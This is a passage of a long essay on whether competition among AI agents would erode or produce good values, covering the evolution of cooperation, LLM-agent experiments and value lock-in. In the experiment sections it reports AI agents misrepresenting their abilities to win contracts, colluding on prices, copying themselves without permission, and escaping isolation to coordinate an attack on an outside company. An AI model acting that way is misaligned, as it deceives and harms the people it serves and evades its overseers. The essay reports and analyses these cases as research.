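Someone who puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% should think an evolutionary future at least 21% likely, if no extinction or AI takeover comes first. Assadi recommends no particular numbers, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future. Yet someone who is 80% confident in each safeguard gets a lower bound of only 0.8%, so the formula doesn't require extreme confidence in any one of them. Even 80% may be hard to justify for the later safeguards, because each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed. If rivals can neither unite nor keep agreements, their weapons may be part of the reason, which would also make a strong defensive advantage less likely.

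It is only a lower bound because the safeguards may fail after they are established. Even a world government that lasted a million years would govern for only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

### Patient savers

Compound growth can also help good values. Imagine two families who start with equal wealth and earn 5% on it each year. One spends 2% of its wealth on itself each year, so its fortune grows at 3%. The other cares about people in the distant future and spends only 1%, so its fortune grows at 4%. After 500 years the second family owns over 99% of their combined wealth. Selection may therefore favour some kinds of altruism over selfishness, because people who care about later generations have reason to wait, while people who want to enjoy their money have to spend it while they are alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of drift towards more altruistic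 values relies on this effect. A related argument is that groups could compete hard first and spend on their values once they are safe. Assadi traces it to Carl Shulman in 2012 and an elaboration by Christiano in 2013.

This is probably the best reason to expect competition to favour good values, but the advantage comes from patience, whatever an agent's values are. A patient paperclip maximiser would do as well as a patient philanthropist. A philanthropist who gives everything to the poor today, because a child dying now matters as much as a child born in 500 years, would lose influence to both.

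Christiano thinks that people who care less about the long term lose influence only once, because the wealth they save for the future can grow as fast as anyone else's. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. If humans start with 99% of the wealth and an unaligned AI with 1%, humans can spend half of theirs on the present and still hold about 98% of what remains for the long run. But if they spend all but a hundredth of it, the AI holds about half. If people also withdraw a little from their savings every year, their share shrinks every year, and the loss is no longer one-time.

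The savers also have to stop saving at some point and spend. If competition never ends, they can't do this without being slowly outgrown by rivals who never intend to spend. A long period of saving may also change what the savers value. Carlsmith warns that agents can come to value for its own sake what they first wanted as a means, and that competition favors agents who do. A family that saves for 500 years, for example, may come to value wealth itself and forget what it was saving for.

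The hope depends on a time when holding on to what one has takes few resources. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept a way of life that farmers had displaced on the continents. Assadi suggests that space may one day offer the same protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, and their inhabitants will have nobody outside to compete with. Competing groups would still have to consume less now for the sake of that distant safety, and he is not sure they would.

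Even if stars were easy to defend, there would still be a race to claim them, and people who wanted to think carefully before launching their probes would claim fewer. Easy defence would then protect a cruel civilisation as well as a kind one, and one reader of Carlsmith's talk observed that nobody could fight a just war to end the cruelty.

### What an unchosen future might contain

Competition can select against what people value without destroying all of it. Carlsmith argues that a world of locusts is less obviously empty than the word suggests. Agents that compete over galaxies have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would presumably be very intelligent. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, this world would be full of conscious beings. It might also be varied, because which agent wins depends on the environment, as when a shark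 beats a gorilla in water but not on land. A world of rivals that keep adapting to one another might be more like an ecosystem than like endless paperclips.

Carlsmith compares the result of unconstrained competition to wild nature, which some people admire and others see as mostly hunger and fear. He thinks such competition could well be very bad, and that this is likely enough that nobody should simply let it happen. Even if it produced a great deal of consciousness and beauty, the future would still have to be mostly great to reach the target, and on the fussier views it almost certainly would not be.

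A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that competition often rewards goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the wealth behind them. If unconscious agents own nearly everything, and one wants staples and another paperclips, the market will efficiently serve both. He also doubted that the benefits of cooperation would preserve love and friendship. Cooperation may benefit agents who can help or harm one another, but that gives them little reason to be kind to the weak.

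## Whether the evolution of cooperation would make competing AI agents moral

Competition produced people, and people feel love, friendship and concern for the weak. Some writers therefore hope that a world of competing AI agents would arrive at values much like ours without anyone having to choose them. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured cooperation among animals and humans.
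2. Human morality grew out of that cooperation.
3. AI agents will compete under similar conditions.
4. So competition will make AI agents moral.

The argument that the evolution of cooperation would make competing AI agents moral is more ambitious than the hope that patient people can keep their values through a long period of competition. If the argument works, some good values give their holders a competitive advantage, so selection would strengthen those values even as it removed values that only put their holders at a disadvantage.

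### How selection can favour helping

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the biologist Martin Nowak uses a simple model in which a cooperator gives up c units of fitness to give someone else a larger benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. When two cooperators meet, each gets 2, and when two defectors meet, each gets 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Whatever the other party does, a defector gets 1 more than it would by cooperating.

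If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, cooperators die out. In a population of 51 cooperators and 50 defectors, a cooperator gets an average of 0.50 per meeting and a defector gets 1.53. Defectors therefore leave more offspring until nobody cooperates and everyone gets 0, whereas each member of a population of cooperators would get 2. Nowak concludes that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism supports it. The review *Human cooperation* (2013) describes such a mechanism as a structure that determines how individuals meet and how they compete to reproduce. So the first step of the argument is true only where such a mechanism exists, and Nowak discusses five.

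One mechanism is kin selection. Relatives share genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the relatives it helps. The biologist William Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when r > c/b, where r is how closely the two are related, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, r must exceed 1/3, so selection favours helping a full sibling (1/2) but not a cousin (1/8). *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper on combining these mechanisms, gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on their genes by helping their relative, the queen. J.B.S. Haldane had joked in the 1930s that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, since the relatedness adds up to 1 in both cases.

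Direct reciprocity works between strangers who may meet again. Suppose that after each meeting there is a chance w of another, and that your partner helps you for as long as you have helped in return. If you always help, you get 2 per meeting over an expected 1/(1 − w) meetings. If you refuse, you get 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping pays if

2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3.

Helping a partner who reciprocates earns more than refusing only if w, the chance of meeting again, exceeds c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If b is 3 and c is 1, refusing earns 3, while helping earns 4 when w is 1/2 but only 2.67 when w is 1/4.

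This shows that cooperation can last once it is common, but not that it will get started. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and gains nothing back. Reciprocators earn more than defectors only if they make up more than half of the population when w is 1/2, or more than one in 18 when w is 0.9.

With indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a reputation for helping others. If q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, cooperation can hold out against free riders when q > c/b, which is again 1/3 here. But Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, point out that in the simplest version, people who help everyone regardless of record do just as well as people who check, so free riders can return if the indiscriminate helpers take over. The norms that keep cooperation stable all treat refusing to help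 someone with a bad reputation as justified.

Two mechanisms depend on how a population is arranged. In network reciprocity, cooperators cluster together and mostly help one another. In group selection, cooperative groups outgrow the rest. Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Defectors do better than cooperators inside each group, but most cooperators live where help is common. Across both groups, the average cooperator gets 1.03 from a meeting and the average defector gets 0.97. If defectors keep increasing their share of each group, the groups will become alike and this advantage will disappear. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models groups that can split in two once they grow large enough, so fast-growing groups produce more new ones.

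### Millidge's case for recognisable values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the fullest version of the hope that competing AI agents would become moral in his talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He contrasts "AI monotheism", where one AI gains all the power, with "AI polytheism", where many AI systems compete, perhaps trillions. Under monotheism, everything depends on that one AI's values. He thinks people have hardly explored polytheism.

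Millidge argues against the view, in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, that extreme competition strips away every value that does not help its holder to win. He points out that plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for another, so species specialise, and each new species creates niches for more. When one species becomes very common, others also gain by evolving to counter it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

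Plankton presumably have no values, so this shows only that competition can produce variety. Humans also evolved under harsh competition, but a group that works together beats individuals who fight each other, and Millidge thinks human feelings evolved to make cooperation possible. Affection holds allies together, play and curiosity help people explore, and anger and envy move them to punish cheats and restrain the powerful. Many animals have versions of these feelings. Human societies refined them into ideas such as charity, honour and justice, and into liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. He suggests that a society of AIs might invent similar things independently. He distrusts attempts to escape competition because, in his view, a population that does so tends to drift towards strange results that nobody values.

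Millidge does not claim that this would happen everywhere. He names six conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- Most interactions can benefit both sides.
- Cheating and deception are possible, and agents need ways to prevent them.
- Agents remember one another and have reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They have limited computing power, so they follow rules such as "do not steal" and do not work out each time whether theft would pay.

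He then gives reasons AI agents might not meet these conditions. Some may be far more powerful than others, or they may merge. They may read one another's minds so well that cheating becomes impossible, and the values that exist to prevent it would lose their purpose. An immortal agent that wants only paperclips may find little to trade with one that wants only staples. And agents with enough computing power might calculate when it is best to betray a partner, even if they usually concluded that it never is.

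In the more speculative part of the talk, Millidge asks why no ancient empire took over the world. His answer is that a pharaoh had to send a general, who might take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, so minds might combine into something much larger, as single cells once combined into animals. He hopes the joint mind would have fairly decent values, because it would have to attract the minds that joined it.

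### Caring and calculating

Commenters on the talk mostly accepted that competing AIs might cooperate, but doubted that cooperating would make them good. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from behaving like a friend because it is useful. The commenter saw little moral difference between doing the useful thing out of habit and calculating it afresh, since people drop a habit as soon as it stops serving them. For example, the commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested a better one. An agent that cooperates out of habit is therefore no more a friend than one that calculates, though it may take slightly longer to betray its allies.

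This weakens Millidge's claim that only enormous computing power would make values unnecessary, since ordinary people abandon rules of thumb every day without such power. Human friendship lasts because evolution built it into people's feelings, which they cannot switch off when a friendship no longer benefits them. An agent that understands strategy may never need such feelings.

One possible reply is that real care makes an agent a better partner. If I can tell that you would stand by me even when you would gain by betraying me, I will trust you with more. Selection might then favour agents that care, if others can tell which ones do. But it would favour caring only about partners, and a binding contract or a check on an agent's code might earn the same trust without caring.

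Another commenter thought evolution could have given humans quite different social instincts, as unlike ours as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's. The defence is that any drive has to keep cooperation stable, which rules out many alternatives, but many others remain. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) studied the reciprocity that many researchers take to be the biological basis of morality. Selection in their model led to a simple norm under which people earn a good reputation by helping the good and refusing to help the bad, and a bad reputation by helping the bad. Many moral traditions praise people who feed prisoners and outcasts, but under this norm they would earn a bad reputation. So even if our moral feelings began with cooperation, some of what people now call morality conflicts with a norm that sustains it.

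The evolutionary history that made humans cooperative also gave them their vices. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich suggest that aliens who evolved by natural selection might well share our selfishness and hunger for power. Anyone who expects competition to make AI agents kind like us has to explain why it would not also make them selfish and power-hungry.

In what appears to be his own reply, Millidge mostly agreed with the critics. He wrote that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always do so. He still thought that many paths might lead to cooperation, but that this cooperation might exclude humans and need not lead to values we would think good. This weakens the conclusion from a claim that competition will make AI agents moral to a claim that it might.

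### Copying, editing and merging

AI agents can do several things that no animal can and that change the conditions for cooperation. The simplest is copying themselves. If selection acts on whatever an agent passes to its copies, such as its program and instructions, two exact copies have a relatedness of 1. Hamilton's rule then favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper, and a copy may sacrifice itself for another.

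But the ability to make copies also weakens an agent's reasons to cooperate with anyone else. An agent that needs a worker can hire a stranger who might cheat, or it can make a copy that will not. One commenter compared the result to a zombie horde, in which an AI that gains computer chips uses them to run more copies, which then go after more chips. Copying also threatens the rough equality of power among agents, because a million copies can act together as one very large agent. Cooperation among copies need not make them kind to others, just as the close cooperation of an animal's cells, which share their genes, doesn't make the animal kind to its prey.

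An AI agent's distant copies may develop different goals, and Millidge compares a copy that starts reproducing for itself to cancer. If agents cannot keep their copies loyal, they will stay smaller, and more independent agents will have to deal with one another.

AI systems may design their successors, which would let them edit the traits they pass on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces the random mutations of biological theory with deliberate design. A person's generosity towards allies often spills over to strangers, perhaps because evolution could not easily separate the two. A designer could try to keep generosity towards allies while removing generosity towards strangers.

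Editing agents also makes their reputations less informative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 51,906 trials in which 25 language models played 38 games. Rates of cooperation differed 48-fold. Among Google's models, they ranged from 8.3% to 56.8% and rose from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's, they ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and mostly fell, though GPT-5.4 recovered to 48.4%. A partner that had learned to trust one model would have known little about how its replacement would behave. Agents may not need a track record if they can read one another's programs, but Assadi doubts that the programs are readable.

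Merging is the most complete form of cooperation, because once two agents have become one, neither can cheat the other. It does not filter out worthless aims, however. Millidge thought that a mind devoted to paperclips would fail to attract members who did not care about paperclips, but a commenter pointed out that it could offer them a share. If the paperclip mind has 99% of the bargaining power and an agent that values staples has 1%, they can form a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both may gain. Merging also leaves everyone outside facing a more powerful agent.

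### Who does the selecting

AI agents might not compete like animals, because people choose which agents to build. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls them. A Human Progress article adds that customers want friendly, accurate AI systems and that companies have reason to supply them. On this account, AI systems are like domestic animals such as dogs, which became friendly to people largely because people kept the friendly ones.

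In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders can judge complex systems only by how they behave, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that deceives people may also gain the freedom to reproduce by itself. The paper cites research in which language models copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable signs that a controlled "breeder" setting is turning into an open "ecosystem".

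Neither setting fully supports the optimist's argument. If people breed AI systems, any goodness in those systems comes from what people select, and it may last only while people keep control. If AI agents compete freely, they can copy and edit themselves and merge with each other, so the conditions that shaped human morality may not hold.

### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to run small versions of this evolution, including a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on models that companies have since replaced. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each started with 10 units of a resource and played 12 rounds in pairs. A donor could give up any amount, and the recipient got twice as much. No agent met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity could not help, but each donor saw what the recipient had last given, what the partner who received that gift had given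 before, and so on for up to three steps. The richest half then survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, those running on GPT-4o became less generous, and those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting progress. In each model's best run, the average share that donors gave rose by 4.35% a generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, against 44% and 47% in the runs that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only if a society starts above some threshold of it, much as reciprocators must be common enough before they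 can do better than defectors.

When donors could also punish recipients by spending their own resources to reduce the recipients', only Claude's agents ended up richer, and they did this in 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents did it in 14.29% and ended up much poorer.

It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they cannot rule out that the models pulled their societies towards habits they already had. If so, the experiment is better evidence that an agent's starting character matters than that competition improves it. The agents also knew the rules and were told to end with as many units as possible, so their generosity may have been strategic.

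*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved multiplication problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their instructions, and nobody told them how the market paid. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using altered versions of a successful agent's instructions. A third version of the experiment removed two agents at random each round, which showed what the alterations did without selection.

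Over ten runs of each version, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where agents inherited instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Without selection, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant, so selection in the market that charged for tokens worked against any drift towards better answers. That market rewarded short answers, which tended to be wrong in this model, even though no agent set out to give useless ones.

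The agents in this experiment never dealt with one another, so it doesn't directly test cooperation. It does bear on Hendrycks's worry about deceptive AI systems, since accuracy mostly disappeared in the market where wrong answers carried no penalty. Linked traits could also support a more optimistic view, because selecting for kindness to partners may strengthen kindness in general if the two are linked in language models. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a finding that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many other ways, which suggests that bad traits can be linked. Nobody has shown that good traits are linked in this way under competition, and a deliberate edit could break the link.

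Other recent experiments had less hopeful results. Pilgrim and colleagues describe one in which agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. In another, an AI system that wrote strategic advice for two competing agents led them to coordinate their prices, so the agents learned to cooperate at their customers' expense.

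*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests newer models in repeated meetings of the kind Nowak describes. The models wrote complete strategies, which the researchers turned into programs. The programs competed in a Moran process, a standard model in which more successful strategies are more likely to replace others, one at a time. An earlier study with older models found that cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones, and the new study tested whether better reasoning would shrink that advantage. An index of the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs ranged from 0.454 to 0.925, depending on the model and how the researchers prompted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest value when it could revise its own strategy. Such a wide range in one game makes any general prediction about competing AI agents hard to defend.

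### When an outsider pays

Suppose two agents run a project together. In each round, each gives up 1 so that the other gains 3, for a net gain of 2 each, but an outsider loses 10. The total is 2 + 2 − 10 = −6, so the world would be better off by 6 per round if the agents stopped cooperating. Their cooperation is stable if the chance of another round is above 1/3, as before, because the outsider's loss does not affect their payoffs. It would be just as stable if the outsider lost 10,000. Better memory, clearer communication and closer monitoring would make the two agents cooperate more reliably, and so harm the outsider more reliably.

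The outsider's loss influences what the agents do only if the outsider can affect them. An outsider who could pay them 5 to stop would lose 5 instead of 10, and the agents would get 2.5 each instead of 2. But the outsider must have something to pay with, know what is happening, and trust the agents to keep the bargain.

Members of a group often cooperate with one another while harming outsiders or the larger whole they belong to. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies Nowak's five mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation to tumours, whose cells may help one another while they harm the body they live in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR, describes how about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack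 on Hugging Face, an outside company, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents found one another during a test, so selection did not produce their cooperation, but the case shows that AI agents can make sacrifices for their group while harming an outsider.

One commenter on Millidge's talk observed that evolution produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. Animals cannot repay kindness or punish cruelty, and modern animal farming depends on a great deal of human cooperation.

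Yet people do sometimes care about animals, distant strangers and people not yet born. Cooperation might explain this in two ways. First, people learn general rules, such as not being cruel, and apply them even where doing so doesn't benefit them. But on Millidge's account, people rely on general rules because they cannot calculate every case, so agents that could calculate would have less reason to extend them. Second, kindness to the weak may be a useful sign of character, because people who might one day be weak would prefer partners who treat weak people well. But this gives powerful agents a reason to be kind only while their power is insecure and others judge how they treat equals by how they treat the weak. People do not always judge this way, since many trust business partners who eat farmed meat.

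If AI agents come to do nearly all useful work, biological humans will be among those who cannot return the help they receive. Millidge hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people take part in AI society. He also wants developers to make as many AI systems as possible share human values, so that these systems can band together against the few that do not. That may be good advice, but it means that developers supply the good values and competition only has to preserve them. One commenter thought that in a world of fast, selfish AI agents, humans would die before the interesting cooperation happened.

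Such a society could be peaceful, honest in its dealings and full of alliances. Another commenter compared it to a world of corporations, which also have reputations and keep agreements. This is useful to people, but the commenter thought a world containing only corporations would be dead.

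## Whether freezing present values would secure a good future

Competition may strip away what people care about, and cooperation among AI agents may not restore it. One possible remedy is to make today's values permanent before competition erodes them. Anyone who proposes this has to show that people could do it and that the result would be good.

### How values could become permanent

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most detailed argument that advanced AI would make this possible. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, had admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and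 as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that people who had it could build an institution that pursues almost any goal faithfully for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would do so.

The institution first has to preserve a record of its purpose. Written records preserve too little, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. A group could instead store a whole mind, either a copy of a human one or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the group meant, and wake it to judge each new case. Digital storage makes such a record very durable. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted between inspections and the institution trusts the majority, the chance of an error is 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the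 institution would keep them far apart.

An institution trying to preserve its values also needs officials who stay loyal. Human officials have desires of their own, but AI officials might not, if developers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem is easier for an institution that already dominates the world than for competing companies. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, spend as long as it liked on testing, and accept systems whose values were only close to its own. The officials' values might still change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly restart them from saved versions, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or put important decisions to a vote among many copies. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their argument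 than of the rest, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

Finally, the institution has to survive the things that ended earlier regimes.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack |
| The death of leaders | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine ends ageing, or AI systems hold office |
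| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventors run out of major things to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one happen | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

Removing only one of the four would not be enough. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the deaths of leaders were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist states, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. The argument is strongest for a single dominant power that controls all four. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such a power could keep a society stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

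Values could also become permanent without an institution of this kind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that people will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their children. A dictator who designed his citizens to adore him would not need to watch them. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and ordinary people might come under pressure to do the same for opinions their neighbours thought beyond question.

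MacAskill now distrusts the term "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody can leave the locked-in state. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never do.

### From ten years to for ever

A regime does not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine lengthened their lives faster than they aged.

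Suppose leaders' first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the last, and they have a 10% chance of losing power in each. They have a 48% chance of lasting seven terms, or 1,270 years, and a 12% chance of lasting twenty, which is over ten million years. They will still lose power eventually, because the 10% risk recurs every term. If the risk also halves with each term, there is about an 81% chance that they never lose power. MacAskill explains in a note that, in general, leaders have a chance of keeping power forever only if their risk per year falls faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed.

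Earlier rulers also wanted to extend their power, and nearly all failed. The risks to a new regime would have to shrink much faster than they did for those rulers, so the idea of escape velocity depends on the technologies in the table. MacAskill gives the founders of the United States as a milder example. Their liberal values have lasted 250 years in modified form, and might last far longer if the United States is the first to build superintelligence and writes those values into AI-enforced institutions.

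He thinks it "reasonably likely" that events within present lifetimes will shape the future for a large part of civilisation's lifespan. One reason is that a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one, and a dominant country would probably try to protect its position. Leaders would also want surveillance and other controls to deal with new weapons, and if they could live indefinitely, they would have a selfish reason to keep those controls. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI might speed up wars and political upheavals so much that people would need a far more stable society just to live out their natural lives in safety.

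MacAskill also expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. On his estimate, about two-thirds of the present variance would remain even for someone who knew how this century had gone. He does not derive the figure, so it is best read as his judgement.

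Finnveden and colleagues give no comparable estimate. They note that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years. They also acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build an institution that its founders could not later change.

### Beliefs that settle without a plan

People might also lock in their beliefs unintentionally if they learn from AI systems that have learned from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

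In the model, 100 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements, tells the AI what he or she believes, and hears back a combination of everyone's beliefs. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence again and again. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. The group settles on the truth if

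100 × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1,

and otherwise it almost certainly becomes confident of something false. Weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

This result is less alarming for an AI with millions of users than it looks, because trust in each person usually falls as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI gives its 100 users a combined weight of 1, then λ₁, the weight for each user, is 0.01, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that a true answer exists and that nobody notices the double counting.

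In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions on four controversial topics from an internet debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and gave them a summary. On every topic the group converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence.

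The real data came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as one would expect if newer versions had absorbed more of what users already thought. The result was weaker when the researchers followed the most active individuals. All six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

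Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. The study did not randomly assign users to versions, and something else may have changed at the same time. It also measures what people wrote to a chatbot, so it cannot show that their convictions became more alike. The study is a reason to watch for this kind of lock-in, but only weak evidence that it has begun.

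### What freezing would cost

The main argument against freezing present values is that every earlier generation would have made a terrible mistake by freezing its own. If the most powerful people of 1700 could have done so, they would probably have made slavery and the subjection of women permanent, and few of them would have seen this as a loss. MacAskill compares using a stored mind to interpret an AI-enforced constitution to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped write required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery.

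The argument from past moral errors does not show which present values are mistaken. If people could tell, they could correct those values before freezing the rest. A critic may reply that any generation will think its ancestors were wrong, whether or not values have improved since. How much that reply weakens the argument depends partly on whether there are moral facts.

Freezing present values might also stop the process that has corrected past mistakes. According to a view associated with the physicist Max Planck, science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and seldom because the older ones change their minds. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, parents and developers who could choose the next generation's values might end moral progress, even in a free country, by making sure their successors agreed with them.

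The choice might also come at a bad time. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade while human institutions work no faster than before. He cited Robert Kennedy's remark that if the American government had had 24 hours rather than 13 days to respond to the Cuban missile crisis, it would probably have acted more aggressively.

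A small calculation shows how the argument works if good futures are a narrow target. Suppose that freezing present values would achieve 3% of the possible value. An open future, in which values can still change, would achieve 50% with probability q and nothing otherwise. Staying open is better if

0.5 × q > 0.03, which means q > 0.06.

So a 7% chance of a mostly-great future would be enough to justify not freezing present values. Risk aversion does not change this, because the scores already account for it.

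The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first. If freezing achieves a share v of the possible value, staying open is better only if q exceeds 2v. An easygoing person who thinks freezing present values would achieve 30% should stay open only if q is above 60%, and someone who thinks it would achieve more than half should never stay open on these assumptions. The calculation therefore gives anyone who doubts that the target is narrow little reason to stay open.

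It also assumes that an open future that fails is worth nothing, when it might be much worse. Suppose there is a probability r that the open future turns out as bad as the best feasible future is good, with a value of −1. Then q has to exceed 0.06 + 2r, so a 10% risk of such a future raises the threshold from 6% to 26%. But failed futures might still be worth something. If they were worth as much as the frozen one, any chance of a great future would justify staying open.

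A society that leaves its values open can still freeze them later, when it knows more, but freezing them is hard to reverse. This favours waiting, unless somebody with worse values is likely to act first.

### What exactly to freeze

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's 2022 book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), complained that MacAskill used one phrase for different things. The argument from past mistakes also applies more strongly to some things a society might freeze than to others.

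If a society freezes its values, meaning its whole view of what is good and who counts, any error in that view becomes permanent.

A society could instead freeze a way of making decisions, such as democratic voting, and let the decisions themselves change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that its members endorse, such as votes or moral reflection. The argument from past mistakes still applies to whatever the procedure cannot correct, especially if the people harmed have no part in it. In 1860, slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 American states, and a constitutional amendment needed the approval of three-quarters of them, so the slave states could block abolition if they stood together. The amendment that ended slavery passed in 1865, after a civil war had broken that veto. An AI that perfectly enforced the original procedure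 would have preserved the veto despite the war. A permanent rule about whether digital minds may vote could also be a mistake that the procedure cannot correct, whether it includes or excludes them.

The argument is weakest against freezing only a few prohibitions. Finnveden and colleagues mention bans on weapons that could destroy civilisation, protections for basic human rights, and a permanent bar on locking in bad and inflexible values. Such rules might prevent the worst futures while leaving most of the good ones possible. Suppose a fully open future has a 20% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 10% chance of being worth −1, for an expected value of 0. If a ban cuts these chances to 18% and 4%, the expected value rises to 0.05, which is better than both full openness and the frozen future worth 0.03.

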